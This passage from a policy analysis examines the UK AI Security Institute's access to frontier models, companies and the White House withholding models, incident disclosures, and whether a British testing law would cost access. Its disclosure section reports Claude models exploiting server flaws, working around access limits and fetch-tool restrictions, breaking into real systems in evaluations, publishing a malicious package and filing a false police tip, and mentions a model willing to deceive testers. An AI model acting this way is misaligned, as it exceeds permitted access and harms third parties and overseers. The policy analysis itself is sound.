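Some companies withheld models from the start. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reported in May 2024 that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release, although this testing was meant to be a focus of its work. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the MPs considered this a breach of the Bletchley agreement and wanted the next government to name the companies responsible. The government cited commercial sensitivity.

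The clearest refusal, if it was one, came in early September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model specialised in cyber security and life sciences, without submitting it to AISI. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Asked about it, the Cabinet Office said AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic and other companies.

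Anthropic had made Mythos 5.1 available only to a set of American organisations, and said it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad "as quickly as possible". The limited release meant that a criminal in Britain could not simply open an account, but also that British hospitals and banks could not use the model to find their own weaknesses and AISI could not advise them on what to expect.

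It is hard to say how free Anthropic was to submit its new model for UK safety review. Over the summer the Trump administration had temporarily banned exports of the previous generation because officials feared that users could bypass its safeguards. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, says Anthropic "declined" to submit the new model, which prompted fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier AI. Dacombe (2026), in *Britain can't ban its way to AI power*, describes AISI's earlier access as patronage that depended on American companies and, officials had come to suspect, on the US government.

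On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had asked both companies to keep the models from AISI until American authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report described in Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Officials wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

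This makes some sense, since a model that is good at finding flaws in software will find them in American software too, and the government may want to repair its own systems first. The reasoning is weaker after the models launch, because withholding them from AISI then mainly stops a friendly government from studying them closely. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a senior American official giving a simpler reason: "because they're American companies".

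The same official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra in the week OpenAI released it, less than three weeks before the other launches. Perhaps the Americans had finished with that model sooner, or officials had applied the policy unevenly. In either case, another government would control AISI's timetable.

By 11 October the Trump administration had withdrawn its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph. American developers could again give AISI models before release. By the next day, when Narayan made his statement on the talks to retain access, AISI was testing the latest models. The interruption was short, and British diplomacy may have helped end it. But several models had launched in the meantime, too early for AISI's renewed testing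 to lead to fixes before their release.

A company that wants to help AISI may have to choose between doing so and offending its own government, so it would be unfair to describe all this as companies breaking their promises. The effect on Britain is much the same, though, and the memorandums with the companies could not prevent it because the White House had not signed them.

### Safety frameworks and open-weight models

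Companies have also been late in meeting the Seoul commitment to publish safety frameworks, which did not involve giving access to models. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with such policies, while 20 companies had signed the commitments. xAI published a draft by the deadline and promised a final version within three months, but took about six.

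Google published a framework, but when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, it did not publish a report on the model's safety until several weeks later. That August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them. Both sides could make a case because the commitments required transparency but set no deadline for reporting on each model.

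These failures are less serious than refusing access to a dangerous model. But a promise to publish a document about one's own policies is easy to keep, and the companies that missed the deadline faced no penalty.

The voluntary arrangements cover developers of open-weight models unevenly. Meta and the French company Mistral both backed the Bletchley statement and signed the Seoul commitments. The Chinese company Zhipu also signed at Seoul, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which make some of the best-known Chinese open-weight models, did not.

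AISI can download an open-weight model without anyone's permission and try to remove the safeguards itself. In that respect it has better access to a Chinese open-weight model than to an American closed one. But it gets the model only after release, when the developer can no longer recall it. So voluntary testing before release matters most for these models, and AISI has its weakest relationships with several of the companies that make them.

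### What Anthropic chose to disclose

Tests before release also miss things that happen while a company is testing a model or using it internally. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of unintended action that Claude had taken on real websites and servers:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
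- submitting a sensitive form that it should not have submitted;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token;
- using link-shortening services to get round limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. In one case Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The tip was false. Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) that Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

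Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact. It still reported them to the White House and the agencies concerned, and published an account that made the company look careless. A company interested only in its reputation would probably not have disclosed them.

But Anthropic made almost every important decision about the disclosure. It decided which records to search, what counted as an unintended action, how serious each case was and when to tell the public. It withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and left out some details for the same reason. These reasons are respectable, but outsiders cannot check them, just as they cannot check the redactions that Byrne raised with Burnham. AISI had no right to the unedited records. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had this kind of problem in mind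 when it said that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents.

Anthropic's earlier disclosure, on 30 July, shows how easily an incident can go unnoticed. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began to review 141,006 of its test runs two days after OpenAI announced its models' attack on Hugging Face, and within a day it had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April.

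The tests were supposed to have no connection to the internet, but Anthropic and the outside firm that built them misunderstood each other and left a connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude took login details and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's real data. In another, it published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything. A later search of 481 million transcripts found four cases, all in tests built by the same firm, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*.

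Without OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic might not have looked when it did, and the victims could not report attacks they had not detected. Voluntary disclosure worked well here because one company's disclosure prompted another's. It also makes developers harder to compare, since a company that searches hundreds of millions of records and publishes the results will appear to have more incidents than one that never looks.

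The United States has started to rely less on companies' voluntary cooperation. On the day of Anthropic's October disclosure, President Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Straits Times. Britain would benefit from those reports only if the Americans or the companies shared them.

### When a test result could cost a company a launch

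Suppose AISI discovers a week before a launch that a new model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, and the developer needs three months to fix it. A rival is about to release a similar model, and investors expect the company to launch on time. The company might wait, or it might add a quick filter and release anyway, arguing that AISI has exaggerated the danger. AISI could tell ministers, who could press the company privately or warn the public, but nobody in Britain could order the company to wait on the ground that the model was too dangerous.

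AISI's record does not show what a company would do in a public disagreement with AISI over whether a model was safe to release, because none of these cases involved one. OpenAI and Anthropic wanted the safeguards they repaired to work, and Mythos 5.1 reached its first users before AISI had any results to dispute.

In the nearest parallel, a private evaluator, Apollo Research, advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4, which had been unusually willing to deceive people in tests. Anthropic published the advice in May 2025 and said it had largely dealt with the problem in the version it released. The company deserves credit for publishing the advice, but following it did not mean giving up a product that was ready to sell, because the version tested was unfinished.

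AISI may have had sharper disagreements with developers in private. It depends on a developer's goodwill for access to future models, which gives it a reason not to criticise the company publicly over an earlier one. The company has even less reason to announce that it overruled a government safety body. Silence from both would therefore not show whether they always agreed or whether AISI was sometimes overruled.

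AISI could make its record easier to judge without waiting for a law. For each major model, it could publish when the developer gave it access, whether it could test the model without safeguards, and whether the developer had fixed the most serious problems by launch. It would not have to reveal how any attack worked. Clark proposed a simpler version in 2024, when he called for the next government to name developers that did not submit their models for testing. Companies might dislike such a list, but they would only have to be open about whether they had kept their promises.

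## Whether binding duties would cost Britain access to models

Reynolds's warning that a testing law could leave Britain without frontier models combines two claims. The first is that developers would respond to a British duty by keeping their models out of Britain, or by no longer letting AISI test them early. The second is that Britain couldn't enforce a duty on companies based abroad. These claims are in some tension, because a company that could safely ignore a British law would have little reason to leave over it. Ministers can still believe both, since a cautious company might leave rather than openly break the law, but they need separate evidence for each.

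### How often developers have held models back

The best evidence on withdrawal comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which GovAI published in June 2026. The paper covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and compares their availability in the EU and Britain with that in the United States. It found that 11% of releases arrived late or never arrived in the EU, and 7% in Britain. That is roughly 41 and 27 releases, so the 68 cases in the dataset seem to count a model twice if its developer held it back from both.

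The researchers then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each case. They tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation, and nine to other causes such as a shortage of computing power or a product that wasn't ready. Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially where companies had trained on personal data. Models that handled images, audio or live video were affected more than those that handled only text. Meta held back most often, with about 26% of its releases affected in the EU and 15% in Britain.

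These attributions are uncertain, because companies rarely publish their reasons for a delay, and a company that dislikes a law has an interest in blaming it. The percentages also give a minor update the same weight as a major new model. The record is much better for the most capable models. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it was ranked first, although European programmers could connect their software to it as soon as Americans could.

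### What the British figure shows

Britain had no frontier AI statute during those eight years, so the 7% can't measure the effect of one. Smith fairly cites the figure as evidence that regulatory friction is already delaying British access, but most of that friction came from a privacy law that Britain has had for years. The figure shows that developers will hold a product back when an ordinary law makes releasing it risky. The lack of an AI statute doesn't guarantee prompt access either. Fortune (2025) reported in January that OpenAI's video generator, Sora, was still unavailable in Britain and the EU after launching elsewhere the month before.

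The difference between the British and EU figures may be more useful to anyone drafting a bill, because Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws. The researchers thought that EU regulators had enforced their law more aggressively and been slower to explain how it applied to language models, as Markeviciute (2026) also reported in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*. If the researchers are right, a regulator can prevent some delays by telling companies early what it expects.

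A safety duty could cause more or less delay than data protection law, depending on what it required. If the Californian company had to wait six weeks for a British regulator's approval, the bank in Leeds would get the model six weeks after its American competitors, unless the company delayed the launch everywhere. If the company only had to give AISI a copy two weeks before launch, and could then release the model whatever AISI found, British customers need not wait. Reynolds's objection is therefore much stronger against compulsory approval than against compulsory access.

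Delay does have economic and security drawbacks. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion to British output each year, so permanently losing the best models would be expensive. Losing one company's model for a few weeks, while its rivals' models remained on sale, would cost a small fraction of that. Smith also raises a security risk. In October, somebody using OpenAI's tools discovered a vulnerability in PHP, a programming language that experts think about 70% of websites use. Defenders who get such tools late may find weaknesses in their own systems after attackers do.

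John Lidiard, one of the GovAI researchers, told Markeviciute that policymakers should consider delays when they design AI rules, but the researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused any. Delays had generally become less common. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any public release from the EU or Britain, although the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025.

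Those rules became enforceable only in August 2026, after the study period. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the researchers qualified their finding about the act. Repeating the study in 2028 would test the withdrawal claim well, because the EU will have had two years of enforceable frontier rules and Britain, on present plans, none. If the gap between them widened, and the new EU delays involved safety evaluations rather than personal data, Reynolds would have a much stronger case. A null result would reassure Britain less than the EU, because the EU's economy is about five times as large and therefore harder for developers to abandon.

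### What companies have said about leaving

No frontier developer appears to have said publicly that it would leave Britain over a safety duty. OpenAI supports binding requirements for the most capable developers, and Burnham told MPs that some people in the labs thought intervention was needed, but neither commits a developer to accepting whatever Parliament passes.

Companies have carried out only some of their threats to leave other markets or withhold models from them. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Within days he said OpenAI had no plans to leave, and it stayed. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next Llama models that could handle images in the EU, because the regulatory environment there was too unpredictable. It did withhold them from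 the EU, but planned to release them in Britain.

In a similar dispute, the British government reportedly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted data. Apple then stopped offering its strongest protection for cloud backups to new users in Britain in February 2025, but continued to sell iPhones there.

In these cases, the companies that carried out a threat stayed in the market but withheld the product that the law made difficult to offer. Under a frontier safety law, that product could be the newest model, so the precedent is only partly reassuring. The realistic danger is that Britain would get some models late or without certain features. If the main developers left Britain entirely, they would be going much further than they have anywhere in Europe so far.

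### Whether AISI would lose its early access

Constantin reported that officials feared AISI would lose its early access to models if a new regulator were created. This fear is plausible, because a company might withhold a model if it thought the results would reach an enforcement team. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

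But AISI also lost access in September 2026, even though Britain had neither a frontier regulator nor a bill to create one. Stan reports that a British official confirmed the White House's request to withhold new models, and Kelly counted two models in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit.

MPs also disagree with ministers about how good the access is. At the July hearing of the Business and Trade Committee, Charlie Maynard said AISI had been unable to verify the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and had produced only interim results on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it had so little time. Narayan disputed the suggestion that AISI had not properly evaluated the models, and offered to send the committee details. If Maynard was right, a law guaranteeing AISI several weeks with each model might improve on the arrangement officials want to protect.

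The American government may threaten British access to models more than the companies do. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, says that the American government ordered Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos offline worldwide three days after Fable's public release. The GovAI researchers concluded that American national security concerns might now obstruct European access more than regulation does. Developers had also begun to offer some models, such as GPT-5.5 Cyber, only to selected organisations, so a model can be unavailable to most of the British market even when no British law restricts it.

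A British statute could make this worse. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. Reynolds's warning would have been stronger if it had covered Washington's reaction as well as the companies'. By October, however, the administration had dropped its objection to early British testing, and The Straits Times reported that Trump's long-standing resistance to binding safety requirements appeared to be shifting. A British law would probably look less hostile if it applied equally to Google DeepMind in London and accepted evidence that American authorities had already examined.

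Ministers are citing a threat that no developer has publicly made. They could learn more by publishing a draft duty and asking OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to say on the record whether they would still give AISI early access under it, and what they would do if they objected. The answers would be self-interested, but a company that publicly promised to stay would find it awkward to leave, and one that said it would leave would at least have to explain which requirement it could not accept.

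### Setting terms for AI sold in Britain

Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Byrne is right about the law, since data protection, online safety and consumer law already bind foreign companies that serve people there. Parliament could make it unlawful to offer a frontier model to British customers unless its developer had met certain conditions.

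Enforcing the conditions is harder. American courts generally won't collect another country's fines, so Britain's leverage would depend on what a company has in Britain or wants from it. In October 2025, for example, Ofcom fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for ignoring its requests for information. 4chan refused to pay and had already sued Ofcom in an American court. A site with no British staff or customers to lose can defy Ofcom for a long time.

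The Californian company could not do so as easily, because it wants to sell to banks, hospitals and government departments. A bank's lawyers would hesitate to sign a contract for a model whose developer was openly defying a British regulator. Many frontier developers also have offices and staff in London. So a condition of sale would work best on the companies that do the most business in Britain, and a regulator might seldom need to collect a fine.

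It would still be weaker pressure than the EU's. Narayan told MPs in July that the United States had 75% of the world's data centre capacity and that Britain barely registered. He planned to build Britain's bargaining power by securing chips, finding more suppliers and specialising in parts of the industry where other countries might come to need British products. That could take years. In the meantime, the government could refuse to buy frontier models from developers that withhold them from AISI. That probably wouldn't require a frontier AI statute, and it would show how much developers value British business.

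*International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) considered these problems when Labour still planned to legislate. It reported on a meeting of experts at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University. One idea was a "London Effect", in which companies also adopt British standards abroad. This is most likely when a separate British version would cost more to maintain than changing the product for everyone. A developer that strengthened a model's safeguards for Britain might well keep them elsewhere, but it could also find it cheap to switch the model off for British accounts.

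Caputo and colleagues recommended that Britain rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where it could, and keep a power to act directly in emergencies. They suggested applying the law to companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on Britain. Unlike a condition of sale, this would cover a developer with no British customers. But a broad definition gives a regulator authority over a company without giving it the means to make the company comply, and a developer with no presence in Britain could respond as 4chan did.

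Europe will soon provide better evidence on enforcement too, because the European Commission can now demand documents and model access from the same American companies, which may comply, negotiate for months or refuse. The ICO's investigation of xAI could provide evidence from Britain. If the ICO ordered xAI to change Grok's safeguards and the company did so promptly, that would be strong evidence against the claim that British duties cannot reach a model developer in the United States, while an order that xAI ignored would support Reynolds.

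### Models that nobody sells in Britain

A condition of sale has little effect on a model its developer uses only internally, since a regulator would see any records of that use only when the model went on sale. It could also lead a developer worried about what the records contained to keep the model to itself or sell it only in other countries.

Open-weight models pose a different problem because a company in China can post one online without opening a British office, signing a contract or charging British customers. Parliament could forbid British businesses to use a particular model and British cloud companies to host it. Law-abiding organisations would comply, but a criminal attacking a hospital could still download a copy from a server abroad.

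Meta's dispute with the EU shows how difficult it is to keep open-weight models out of a region. The licence for Meta's open-weight image models denied rights to people and companies based in the EU, but a European who ignored it could still get the files. If a developer has to rely on users' honesty to keep its own model out, a foreign government is unlikely to do much better.

Caputo and colleagues suggested offering open-weight developers free evaluations and safety certificates. This might appeal to a Chinese company that wanted British hospitals to trust its model, and AISI could test the model before release if the company sent it early. A company that didn't care about British customers would have no reason to take part. Duties on closed models would still help, because safeguards on the strongest closed model give hospitals time to repair their systems before an open model matches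 its capabilities.

### What the companies already owe in Europe and California

Frontier developers that sell in the EU already have binding duties there, and the largest also have duties in California. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found four duties that recur in the state and international laws it examined. Developers must maintain a safety framework, publish it (often with redactions), assess a model's dangerous capabilities and take steps to reduce the risks. Nearly all the laws also require companies to protect their models from theft, and most protect whistleblowers.

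The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. Meta refused to sign, but the act still applies to it. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

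| | EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | California's SB 53, for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety documents | Technical documentation for the authorities; under the code, a safety framework and a report on each model | A published safety framework and a public report with each new model |
| Testing | The developer must test the model, and the Commission can demand access to evaluate it | The developer must describe its tests and any role for outsiders, but the state has no right to test |
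| Serious incidents | Report without undue delay | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Internal use | Mainly covered through the risk assessment of models that will go on sale | Send the state summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk |
| Power to stop a release | The Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market | None |
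| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million for each violation |

If Parliament required the Californian company to send a British regulator the same framework, model reports and incident reports, the extra cost would be small, because the company has already written them. Most of that cost would come from any differences in the British rules. If Britain defined an incident differently from both California and the EU, for instance, the company would need a third reporting procedure, and its lawyers would have to apply three definitions during an emergency. A clause that accepted either the Californian or the EU version would avoid this, and would fit Caputo and colleagues' advice to rely on foreign regulators. A company would probably not abandon its British customers over a duty like that.

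A British duty would add modest protection. Some of the most useful documents are confidential, and since Britain is outside the EU, it has no right to the reports that developers send to Brussels. California does not automatically share its incident reports either. A British duty would give the regulator its own copies, including accounts of incidents that affected British hospitals or banks, and could make it an offence to mislead the regulator. It would also protect Britain if disclosure rules elsewhere were weakened. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws, so Californian reports may not always be available.

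Documents would not by themselves make the hacking model safer. A regulator could read that the company had tested the model's ability to break into networks and found the risk acceptable, but would have no independent result to compare with that judgement. Matching the EU more fully would mean adding the Commission's powers to evaluate a model and require its withdrawal. Even those powers don't oblige a developer to submit every model to a public body for testing before release.

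Compulsory pre-release access for AISI would therefore go further than either law, and neither is evidence of how developers would react to it. The leading companies have already given AISI early models and engineers' time, so the work would be familiar to them and the main new burden would be losing the right to refuse.
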